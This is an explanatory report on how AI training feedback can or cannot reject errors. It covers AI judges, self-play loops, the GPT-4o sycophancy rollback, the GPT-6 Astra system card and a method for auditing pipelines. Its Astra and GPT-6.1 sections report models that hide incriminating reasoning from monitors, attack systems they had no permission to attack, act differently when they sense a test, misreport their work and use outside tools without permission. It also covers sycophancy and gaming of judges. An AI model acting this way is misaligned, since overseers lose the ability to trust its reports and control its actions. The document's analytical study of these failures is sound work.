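A hurried person may accept a false argument because it is fluent and comes with statistics, while an AI judge may accept text that no person would. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols or stock openings raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. When researchers trained a model on feedback from a judge with this weakness, 94.26% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Written principles can specify what an AI judge should value, but they don't remove weaknesses of this kind.

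Human judges are more plausibly independent of the model than AI judges are, because they can look at the world, run an experiment or ask someone with direct knowledge, though they don't always do so. Raters may share misconceptions that the model learned from human writing, and a rater who asks a chatbot for the verdict adds no independent information. To discourage this, Wen and colleagues disabled copying in their interface for evaluating programs and dismissed trainees whose evaluations read like ChatGPT's. Rater audits can check for this in a working pipeline. A different brand name is weak evidence that an AI judge is independent of the model, so the overlap in their errors has to be measured on questions with known answers.

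Both kinds of judge can also become less reliable as the policy changes. A reward model learns from early outputs but has to score later ones that look different, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness. An AI judge that scores each new output directly avoids this, but its knowledge stays fixed while the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. These figures come from comparing fixed sets of outputs, and nobody has yet tracked the decline in AI judges directly during reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues did measure a decline in human judges, by testing them on outputs from before and after RLHF.

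## Self-play and self-training, with and without an outside check

A fixed judge falls behind as the model it scores improves. Self-play avoids this because the opponent or examiner is a copy of the model and improves along with it. The best-known success is DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017), which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate, and became stronger than any person. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that self-play has been hard to carry over to language, partly because the rules of a game define a win or a loss, while the checks available for text are often weak.

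If both copies of a chess program overlook the same attack, the mistake can last for thousands of games because neither copy exploits it. But if one copy stumbles on the attack, it wins under the rules, regardless of how either copy assessed the position, and training then makes the losing moves less likely. A language model that marks its own answers has no such outside check. If most copies answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia and one answers "Canberra", a majority vote marks the correct answer wrong.

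### What a closed loop cannot gain

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, put a limit on what a model can learn from its own output. They use mutual information, written I(X; Z), which measures in bits how much knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about X. Here X stands for the facts the model should learn and Z_t for the model after t rounds of training. In each round the model generates some text, and the next model learns only from that text. The data processing inequality then gives:

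I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t)

Processing data can preserve or lose information about its source but can't add any. Random sampling doesn't help, because random numbers carry no information about that source.

Suppose Canberra and Sydney are equally likely to be the capital, and a model has learned the answer from one source that names the right city 80% of the time. The model then has 0.28 bits of the one bit needed to settle the question. A second model trained on a million pages written by the first would still have at most 0.28 bits. If errors in training reverse the answer 10% of the time, the second model is right 74% of the time and has 0.17 bits.

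An outside signal S, such as a test suite or the rules of a game, raises the limit:

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t)

The last term is the information that S adds to what the model already has. In the example, a second independent source that is also right 80% of the time would raise the limit from 0.28 to 0.46 bits.

Li, Sun and Deng go further and argue that a closed loop will usually get worse, because each round works from a finite sample and makes errors. They describe a judge model that had to infer what a user wanted and then decide whether a reply complied. When they trained it repeatedly on its own verdicts, it accepted fewer replies each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the replies had not changed. This fits their account, but they give no figures, and the inequality is also consistent with a judge that grew more lenient or stayed the same.

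The inequality also doesn't stop a model from becoming more accurate. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gives its most common answer to each one 60% of the time. That answer is right on seven of the questions. On the other three it is wrong, and the model gives the right answer 30% of the time. Its average accuracy is 51%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70% without any information from outside, but it now gets the other three questions wrong every time.

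A model can also work out consequences of what it knows. One that has learned the rules of multiplication but answers 17 × 24 carelessly could calculate the product step by step, get 408, and train on the result. Mutual information doesn't measure this computation. The product of two given numbers is fixed, so a model's mutual information with it is zero however well the model multiplies. Most self-play experiments use mathematics or programming, where much of the difficulty is of this kind, so the inequality is little help in predicting how far they can go. It matters much more for facts that reasoning can't supply, such as which city a country chose as its capital.

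### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

The simplest closed loop rewards the model's most common answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each math problem 32 times, then gave one point to every answer that matched the most common one and zero to the rest. They took the problems from existing collections but hid the correct answers from the training program.

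This reward works as well as an answer key when most of the answers are right, but it penalises the right ones when most are wrong, so whether training helps depends on how often the majority is right.

When trained on two of the three problem collections, the model roughly doubled its original score on separate competition problems and did about as well as one trained with the correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it at first improved at the same rate, then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the final performance of training with correct answers. After that, its accuracy collapsed because it had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

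The reward rose sharply as this happened, because the answers always match when a model gives the same one to every question. Once all the answers match, every reward is equal, so no update moves the model away from that answer. The collapse also occurred on MATH, one of the easier collections, when training ran for more than two passes through the data.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies, one of which was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. A set 1% the size of DAPO was enough. These answers are an outside check, even though they are used only to choose which version of the model to keep. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse, and the model then did about as well as one trained with correct answers on all of DAPO.

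The third remedy was to take the majority answers from the original model once, before training, and use them as a fixed key. Training stayed stable and the results were about as good. A fixed key contains no information that the original model lacked, but it doesn't change during training, and a model that gave every question the same answer would score badly against it.

The early gains are hard to interpret because the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also improved when coin flips decided its rewards. Some of the improvement from self-agreement may therefore not have depended on any information about which answers were right.

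### When the model also writes the questions

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the existing problems too. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and if a share p of the answers match the majority, the Challenger earns:

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

A question earns a reward of 1 when half of the Solver's answers agree, and 0.2 when nine in ten agree. The program subtracts a penalty for questions with similar wording. It then keeps the questions on which three to seven answers in ten match the most common answer, and trains the Solver to give that answer.

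Over three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests rose by 6.49 points, while the labels it trained on became less accurate. Huang and colleagues treated GPT-4o's answers as correct and checked the majority answers used as labels against them. By that measure, 79.0% were right in the first round, 69.0% in the second and 63.0% in the third. The questions also got harder. The first-round Solver answered 59.0% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47.0% of the third round's.

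These go together because the Challenger's reward is highest for questions that divide the Solver, and a majority vote is least reliable on those questions. Test scores eventually fell too. A model with 0.6 billion weights scored highest after the first round, while the one with 4 billion improved for three rounds and then dropped from 49.07 to 46.52 in the fourth, still above its original 42.58.

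Later experiments ran the loop for longer. In *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the same 4-billion-weight model's score started at 46.17, peaked at 49.10 in round three and fell to 34.60 by round ten. By then, its majority answers were right on only 2.06% of the valid questions.

Many of the questions were not valid. A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged 76.5% of a sample to be well posed in round one and 39.5% in round five. Suppose a question asks for the area of a rectangle but gives only one side, 4 metres. Different attempts will assume different lengths for the other side, so the answers will split, and the Challenger will get as much reward as it would for a hard but sound question. Huang and colleagues had expected their filter to remove ambiguous questions, but in round five it lowered the share of valid ones to 27.64%.

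To test whether the invalid questions were harmful, the researchers trained the model separately on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions, and the other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The model scored 46.54 after training on the set with invalid questions, hardly better than before training, and 49.91 after training on the set with repaired ones.

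The researchers' own method, R-Quest, first teaches the Solver to answer "INVALID" to a faulty question. It then uses the Solver's verdicts to help decide which questions to reward and which to add to the training set, and uses a frozen copy of the base model to check for questions that repeat the same task in different words. R-Quest reached its highest score, 51.92, in round ten. Removing the validity check caused performance to collapse in the later rounds, while removing the repetition check caused only a mild decline.

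R-Quest makes no calls to a stronger model once the loop is running, but it still depends on outside labels. The training data in every round includes examples that GPT-5.6-Sol labelled to teach the Solver to recognise faulty questions. The labels had little direct effect, since the first stage of training raised the score by only 0.9 points. They seem to have helped mainly by keeping the questions sound. Even with R-Quest, only 54.69% of the majority answers to valid questions were right by round ten, yet the model's scores held up.

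A developer can also look for a warning sign inside the training loop. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict. When they ran R-Zero for 15 rounds, this measure of novelty reached zero in round three, accuracy peaked in round four, and the decline began in round nine. They propose stopping when the measure stays low for two rounds. This could keep a developer from training too long, but the measure doesn't distinguish new correct answers from new mistakes, since both are hard to predict.

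### Letting a program settle the answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, kept the self-written tasks but had the programming language Python decide who was right. One model plays both roles. It writes a short program and an input for it, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then attempts one of three kinds of task:

- predict the output from the program and the input
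- find an input that produces a given output
- write a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs

Python checks every answer. If the model predicts that a program will return 7 and the program returns 8, the prediction is wrong, even if the model predicted 7 in all its other attempts. The model also writes the tasks. Its reward for writing a task rises with the share of its attempts to solve it that fail, but is zero if they all fail or all succeed.

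Before accepting a task, the system runs its program twice and rejects the task if the outputs differ. The model started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where Qwen models can also improve with uninformative rewards. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on collected problems.

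The checker checks only the program's output, so it can't reject other faults. The Llama model occasionally wrote reasoning that worried the researchers, but the reward couldn't penalize this when the answer was right.

Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero scored 1.0 to 3.5 points higher than Absolute Zero in mathematics on all four base models they tried. This is weak evidence that the outside check adds little, because R-Zero had practised mathematics questions while Absolute Zero had practised programming, and the comparison used R-Zero's scores from before its decline.

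*Propose, Solve, Verify* provides a cleaner test because it removes the check from an otherwise identical system. One model writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do for every permitted input. Another writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a tool called Verus checks the proof. Unlike a test suite, Verus accepts a program only if the proof covers every permitted input.

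Verus has no false positives, but it has some false negatives because it may reject a correct program whose proof is incomplete. Wilf and colleagues fine-tuned the solver on accepted programs and discarded the rest, because penalising every rejected program would have penalised some correct ones.

The system began with 274 problems that people had originally written for another language. After self-play, the solver got 65.63% of these right on the first attempt, compared with 34.46% when it trained without new problems. When the researchers skipped the check and trained on every program the solver wrote, it got 31.82%. On two other sets of problems, skipping the check reduced the score from 25.25% to 11.31% and from 16.18% to 7.75%. Removing other parts of the system, such as the proposer's difficulty labels for earlier problems, lowered the scores much less.

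Verus guarantees only that a program meets its specification. If the specification asks only for a sorted list, Verus will accept a program that always returns an empty list. Verus also checks that specifications are well formed, but nothing in the loop checks whether a program that meets them would be useful.

### A gate that checks the questions and not the answers

In self-play, an executor or proof checker can both screen tasks for training and mark the answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two jobs in *Survive or Collapse*. They used Qwen3-4B-Base in a system modelled on Absolute Zero, in which the model writes Python programs as the proposer and predicts their printed output as the solver.

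They varied the solver's reward, the proposer's reward, and whether a gate filtered the programs used for training. The solver's reward was based either on Python's output or on the share of its 16 answers that matched, so if 12 matched, each of those received 0.75. The proposer received more when the solver did badly, as measured against either Python's output or the output the proposer had claimed. When the gate was on, it admitted a program only if it ran successfully twice with the same output. When it was off, the system trained on anything it could parse.

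The researchers ran seven of the eight possible combinations, then repeated them in a small artificial language with 15 operators, where every expression that can be evaluated gives exactly one whole number. The last two columns show the share of test outputs the model predicted correctly.

| Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
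| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claim | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claim | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | Before training | None | 0.14 | 0.53 |

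In Python, accuracy rose from 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71 with the gate, but fell below 0.01 without it, regardless of the reward. The third row is the most surprising because training remained stable and reached 0.67 even though both rewards depended only on the model's own outputs and the gate did not examine any answers.

Without the gate, the two kinds of solver failed in different ways. Within about 200 steps, those rewarded for agreement agreed with themselves almost perfectly but were almost never right. For those rewarded for the true output, the proposer began to write programs with no single true output. For example, a Python program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time it runs, so a correct prediction earns the reward only by luck. The researchers say that this made the reward uninformative. That may not be the whole explanation, since rewards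 decided by coin flips have seldom done so much damage to other models.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one. Their second task doesn't fully support the claim about rewards. In the small language, solvers rewarded for the true output scored 0.50 and 0.58 without the gate, close to the 0.53 they started from. The researchers explain that the language itself acts as a gate, because it can't produce an ambiguous result. On this reading, stability depends on every question having one definite answer, and a separate filter is only one way to ensure this. The test had 150 items, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference between 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it is within sampling error.

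The first half of the claim conflicts with the results of Shafayat and colleagues. The gate guarantees only that problems have definite answers. The competition problems in DAPO already do, yet rewarding agreement on them still led to collapse. Several differences could explain the conflict. Pu and colleagues used a penalty for drifting from the original model that was ten times as strong. Their solver also trained on at most about 90,000 answers, whereas the model trained on DAPO had produced more than 200,000 before it began to decline. The gate may therefore have delayed a collapse that would have appeared in a longer run.

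It is also unclear how much of the rise from 0.14 to 0.67 depended on agreement. None of the seven runs used random rewards, so the experiment can't show how much the model learned from the majority answer and how much it would have gained just by practising the format of the task.

The researchers also let increasing shares of failing programs through the gate, using the configuration with no outside reward. At 5%, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed. It was still 0.651 at 20%, then fell to 0.004 at 40%. At 40%, an average over several kinds of test was 0.329, slightly above its starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

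A gate with a 40% leak has a Youden's J of 0.6, and theory predicts that learning with a noisy reward fails only when J reaches zero. The comparison is loose, because the theory concerns verdicts on answers, while this J measures how well the gate sorts programs. But self-play can compound errors, since each bad program the gate admits affects what the proposer writes next.

In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy fell to 0.420 by step 450, compared with 0.674 for a gate that stayed strict. Yet the run with a 5% leak from the beginning ended at 0.668. The researchers report no repeat runs, so the difference between the two leaky runs could be due to the timing of the leak or to chance. The same caution applies to what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. Without the gate, a solver rewarded for agreement collapsed faster in Python when its proposer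 had access to the true outputs, supposedly because clean, well-structured programs make it easier to agree. But in the small language, the solver whose proposer had that access ended with the higher score, 0.38 against 0.18.

Even a strict gate doesn't keep the model improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the pool, and accuracy levelled off once the solver had exhausted the old ones. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

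### How far internal signals can go

These experiments make a reasonable case for internal signals. With the gate on, marking the solver's answers against the true output added only four points to what agreement achieved. Agreement also matched an answer key on two of the three collections used by Shafayat and colleagues. Pretraining seems to leave models with abilities they use only some of the time, and an internal signal can make them use those abilities more reliably. Where people are poor judges, such a signal could even be better than human feedback. For example, if a model asked for Australia's capital says "Canberra" in six samples out of ten, its majority answer would be a better training signal than a rater who thinks the capital is Sydney.

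Internal signals can also draw on answers to different questions. Suppose a model usually says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but also says that the Australian Parliament meets in Canberra and that a country's parliament normally meets in its capital. A majority vote on the first question would reinforce "Sydney". A reward for internal coherence, meaning how well answers to many related questions fit together, could favour "Canberra", because changing that one answer removes the conflict. The model would then have corrected a mistake without outside feedback. This is consistent with the information bound, because the model's other beliefs already implied the correct answer.

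To be convincing, a method that rewards agreement among a model's answers would have to beat random rewards on the same model and keep working through a long run in which nobody uses known answers to decide when to stop. Average scores are not enough, because they can rise when a model merely becomes more consistent. Results matter most on questions where the model's most common answer was wrong before training. Rewarding agreement at first reinforces those wrong answers, so any improvement would have to come from something the model learned on other questions.

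False beliefs can fit together as well as true ones. If a model has learned from its training text that Sydney is Australia's capital and that Parliament and the embassies are there, a reward for coherence will preserve the error, as would AI judges that share the model's mistakes. Researchers could test for this by training one model on scattered false statements and another on a consistent false story, then rewarding both for coherence. If the reward corrected only the first model, it would be useful for removing slips and contradictions, but the second model would still need an outside check.

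## What developers' training reports and incidents show

A self-play experiment may have only one or two reward signals, but a commercial model gets many at once, and its developer may describe them in a few sentences. The three questions still help readers separate what the developer trains for from what it only tests.

According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1's long run of RLVR could reject wrong answers to problems that a program can check. For traits that no program can check, such as tact, the only feedback during reinforcement learning came from the reward models used in the last round. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiments with documents about Claude's constitution, the documents influenced the model, but only the later reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless behaviour, could penalise what the model wrote.

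OpenAI has published accounts of its own training and of a release that went wrong. More recently, it cancelled a release because of test results.

### How an update to GPT-4o came to flatter users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The fuller of OpenAI's two explanations, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also describes how the company trained such models.

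After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for each response. These signals cover whether the response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI doesn't disclose who or what produces each signal, or how much weight each one has.

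The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This could happen without any change in the primary signal's scores. Suppose a user shows the model a poor business plan. The primary signal scores honest criticism 0.8 and flattery 0.5, while the signal based on clicks scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the clicks count for 20% of the reward, criticism earns 0.72 and flattery 0.58. If they count for half, criticism earns 0.60 and flattery 0.70, so training makes flattery more likely. A pipeline can therefore train a model towards a flaw even when one of its signals correctly scores the flawed response lower.

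The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI says it often tests changes separately and then combines them. Suppose honest criticism starts 0.30 ahead of flattery, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.12. Any one change leaves honest criticism 0.18 ahead, but all three together put it 0.06 behind. Testing the changes separately would not reveal this reversal, so the combined model needs to be tested too.

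### Why the warnings did not stop the release

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

| Source of feedback | Target | Verdict on the flattering model | What the verdict could change |
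|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward signal | Not disclosed | Held sycophancy in check until the update weakened its influence | The weights |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward | Users' approval | Sometimes favoured agreeable answers | The weights |
| Automated tests before release | Performance on prepared prompts | Generally good, with no specific test for sycophancy | The release decision |
| Trial with a small group of users | Users' approval and usage | Positive | The release decision |
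| Expert testers | The Model Spec and their own judgement | Uneasy, but not specific | The release decision |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, but no release test covered it. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. It released the model because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

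The user trial was a poor check on this particular update because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward came from the same kind of clicks. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers were a more independent check, but their warning of "slightly off" was weak on what Reynolds calls attribution, because it didn't identify what to fix. Developers also had to weigh it against favourable numbers.

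By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in ChatGPT, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Neither step trained the model to flatter less. The new prompt did not change the model's weights, and the rollback replaced them with an older set.

### What the episode establishes about causes

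The sycophancy appeared with the update, so something in the update very likely caused it. The rollback can't show which part, because it reversed everything at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each change may have contributed. It had seen user memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

A developer could separate the effects of three changes by training eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and measuring flattery in each. Pu and colleagues used this kind of design for their gate and rewards, but OpenAI reports no such comparison for GPT-4o. The clicks are a likely cause according to the theory of sycophancy, but the theory can't show how much they contributed.

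OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the usual ways OpenAI teaches models to apply the Model Spec, whereas the later account describes a reward based on those clicks as new in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in another way, but neither statement describes such a use.

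The first statement promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may reduce empty praise, which people can tire of, but the target would still be approval, and a user could stay satisfied with a wrong answer for years.

OpenAI's admissions about its release process are stronger evidence than its explanation of what caused the sycophancy. It was in a good position to know whether it had a test for sycophancy and what its testers had said, and it gained little by admitting that it had launched the model despite their unease. It also promised to block future launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when user trials look good.

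### What GPT-6 Astra's training could reject

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a much more capable model, released in September 2026, that can use tools and carry out long tasks on its own. The company says its alignment work on Astra ranged from choosing pretraining data to grading answers in reinforcement learning. Choosing data influences the model but can't reject what it does, as grading can.

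The card's clearest example of a rejection signal is a penalty for cheating and unauthorised actions during training tasks. The penalty applies when the model's own conduct breaks a rule, and it changes the weights. OpenAI's brief description doesn't cover what detects the cheating or how often it goes unnoticed, so outsiders can't use it to estimate the signal's Youden's J.

OpenAI also trains Astra against prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. An automated attacker called GPT-Red writes the attacks, and Astra has to resist them while still completing the user's task. This resembles self-play, because the attacker can look for new weaknesses as the model improves, and it is often fairly clear whether an attack succeeded. On OpenAI's internal test, the share of attacks that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. In a separate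 test of prompts designed to get round Astra's refusals, half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, so resisting them required more than recognising familiar attacks.

It is harder to tell whether Astra's training in honesty and good judgement includes feedback that can tell it it is wrong. OpenAI says it teaches the Model Spec by having Astra work through many examples of how the principles apply in real situations. If these examples contain finished answers for Astra to imitate, they only influence what it writes. If Astra writes its own answers and a grader scores them, the grader can reject them. The description fits either method, and OpenAI may use both.

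OpenAI has reason not to penalise the content of the reasoning that Astra writes out before it acts. Monitoring systems check this reasoning for signs of misconduct, and penalising incriminating thoughts could teach the model to leave them out, which would make it harder to monitor without making it behave better. OpenAI is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the content of this reasoning. Even so, Astra's control over what it writes there increased during reinforcement learning, and it is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information. OpenAI is still investigating why, but rewards for other things seem to have changed the reasoning indirectly.

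### Whether the penalties carry over

A penalty would be of limited use if it stopped only the exact forms of cheating that came up in training. To test whether it also stopped others, OpenAI planted copies of the answers to very difficult hacking exercises in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the real problem 1.3% of the time. OpenAI says it had not built training tasks to match this test.

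Another test, which OpenAI designed after Astra's training had ended, measured how often a model looks for a way around barriers such as an access-denied message. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. These results are consistent with the penalties' effect carrying over partly to new situations. But the two models also differ in pretraining data, abilities and other parts of their training, so the results can't show how much of the difference is due to the penalties.

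The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. So Astra mostly obeyed a clear prohibition but was less reliable at inferring an unstated one.

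Astra also expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples when Apollo Research, an evaluation group, tested it at one of its higher reasoning settings. Apollo concluded that, partly for this reason, low rates of bad behaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test can behave differently in real use.

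The system card also includes a test built from conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. OpenAI checks whether the new model repeats those errors, so the users' complaints in effect provide an answer key. If "Sydney" had been one of the errors, the test could detect it in every later model. But the test would help correct the error only if OpenAI also used the complaints, or something it learned from them, in training.

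### What a written standard adds

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

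The Spec sets a target, but it affects a model's weights only when it is used in training. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it trains its models to respect the Spec's boundaries. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version and said it was exploring new training methods.

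Some of the five values are easier to check than others. If a model says it ran a test, a program can check the log to see whether it did. But a grader has to use its own judgement to decide whether the model treated a grieving user with care, and it may reward gentle phrases that the user would find empty.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that in many of the new examples, several considerations already favour the same answer, so the examples don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The objection also applies to graders. If honesty, care and the user's wishes all support the same reply, a grader will approve it whichever of the three it applies, and the model doesn't learn which should prevail when they conflict. The clerk in Baines and colleagues' experiment had the same problem until its training included conflicting examples. Training examples where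 the values conflict would therefore be more informative, although people may also disagree more about the right verdict.

OpenAI also directly measures how well its models comply with the Spec, which shows how far they still fall short. It reports that its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on an earlier version of this measure.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the rejection of a whole model

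On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was worse than its predecessor in two areas, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, at times using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. However, it was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help.

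The alignment tests measured the model's own behaviour, and the model could fail them by being wrong, so the answer to two of the three questions is yes. But cancelling the release left the model's weights unchanged, so it protected the public without correcting the model.

A failed release test can still affect later weights through the developer's response. Zeff reports that OpenAI would instead work on making future models safer. It had already responded similarly to an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which earlier OpenAI models behaved badly while working on difficult hacking problems. According to its account of the work leading up to Astra, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training, among other changes. In such cases, people have to work out what went wrong and turn it into new data or a new penalty.

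A developer could also train several candidates and release one that passes the release test. The test then affects which weights users get without changing any candidate's weights. Choosing one of eight candidates conveys at most three bits of information about the desired behaviour (2³ = 8), whereas reinforcement learning can use a separate reward for every answer. Release tests are therefore a slow way to teach a model the desired behaviour, though they can be effective at preventing the release of a bad model.

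Training the next model on the scenarios that the last one failed can make the test worse at detecting flaws. Suppose half of all candidates have a serious flaw, and 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones pass a test. About 18% of the models that pass are then flawed. If training on the test's scenarios raises the flawed models' pass rate to 60% without removing the flaw, 40% of the models that pass will be flawed, even though the overall pass rate has risen from 55% to 75%. OpenAI avoided this problem for some of Astra's tests by building them after training had finished. It would need new tests for any model it trains on what those revealed.

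### Why GPT-6.1 Astra might have got worse

Jain described what the tests found but not what caused it. One possible cause is a reward for finishing tasks. Suppose a model can't complete a task. It gets no points if it reports the failure or if the checker catches it falsely claiming success, and one point if the checker misses the false claim. If the checker catches nine in ten false claims, lying still earns 0.1 points on average while honesty earns 0, so training favours lying. Subtracting more than about 0.11 points for each false claim caught would reverse this.

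This explanation fits a model that was better at finishing tasks and worse at reporting on them. It also fits OpenAI's account of coding work by its earlier models, which attributed misaligned behaviour to eagerness to complete the task combined with a permissive reading of instructions. But a change in the fine-tuning data or a weaker penalty for unauthorised actions could produce the same two regressions. To decide between these explanations, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with one of these factors changed and run the same tests again.

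OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Comparing the two models can show whether honesty improved, but not why, if OpenAI changed several parts of the training between them.

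## How to test whether a pipeline contains feedback that can reject

System cards rarely give enough detail to show whether a grader judged the model's own outputs, or how often the grader was wrong. An auditor with access to the training run can determine both. The auditor needs a sample of the model's outputs, reliable labels for them, the grader exactly as training uses it, and enough computing power to repeat parts of the run. The grader may be a program, another model or a group of raters.

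### Write down the target and check the labels

The auditor first writes down the target, because a judge that does well against one target may do badly against another. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which judges scored medical answers against written criteria. A strong judge applied the criteria reliably, yet judges without the criteria preferred the answers the model gave before training on 78.4% of prompts. The fault was in the criteria, so a more accurate judge would not have helped. An audit of such a pipeline should label outputs twice, once against the criteria and once against what the developer wants.

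The labels need checking too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 16.4% of the answers collected as a model's errors were actually right, either because the answer key was incomplete or because the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. The checker's settings also matter. Two configurations of the same mathematics checker gave different verdicts on 49.9% of a set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The auditor therefore has to test the checker in the version and with the settings that the training run uses.

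### Follow one error into the weights

The auditor then picks a mistake that the model often makes and follows it through an update. If the mistake is "Sydney", the log should contain the sampled answer, the verdict, the reward, and the probability of "Sydney" before and after the update. This can reveal that a filter discards the answer before anyone judges it, that the judge rejects it only for its length, or that the verdict goes to a dashboard but never to the training program.

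The probability of "Sydney" can fall even if the verdict had no effect, because the other examples in the batch change the same weights. To isolate the verdict, the auditor can run the update twice from the same saved weights, once with the real verdict and once with it reversed. For the model that gives Sydney a probability of 0.60, trained with REINFORCE and a fixed baseline of 0.30, a reward of zero changes Sydney's logit by −0.12 and a reward of one changes it by +0.28. The difference of 0.40 is due to the verdict alone. If the two updated copies are identical, the verdict had no effect on the weights.

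A complete trace establishes what Reynolds calls uptake for one error. It leaves open whether the judge usually gets its verdicts right.

### Measure the judge on outputs with known labels

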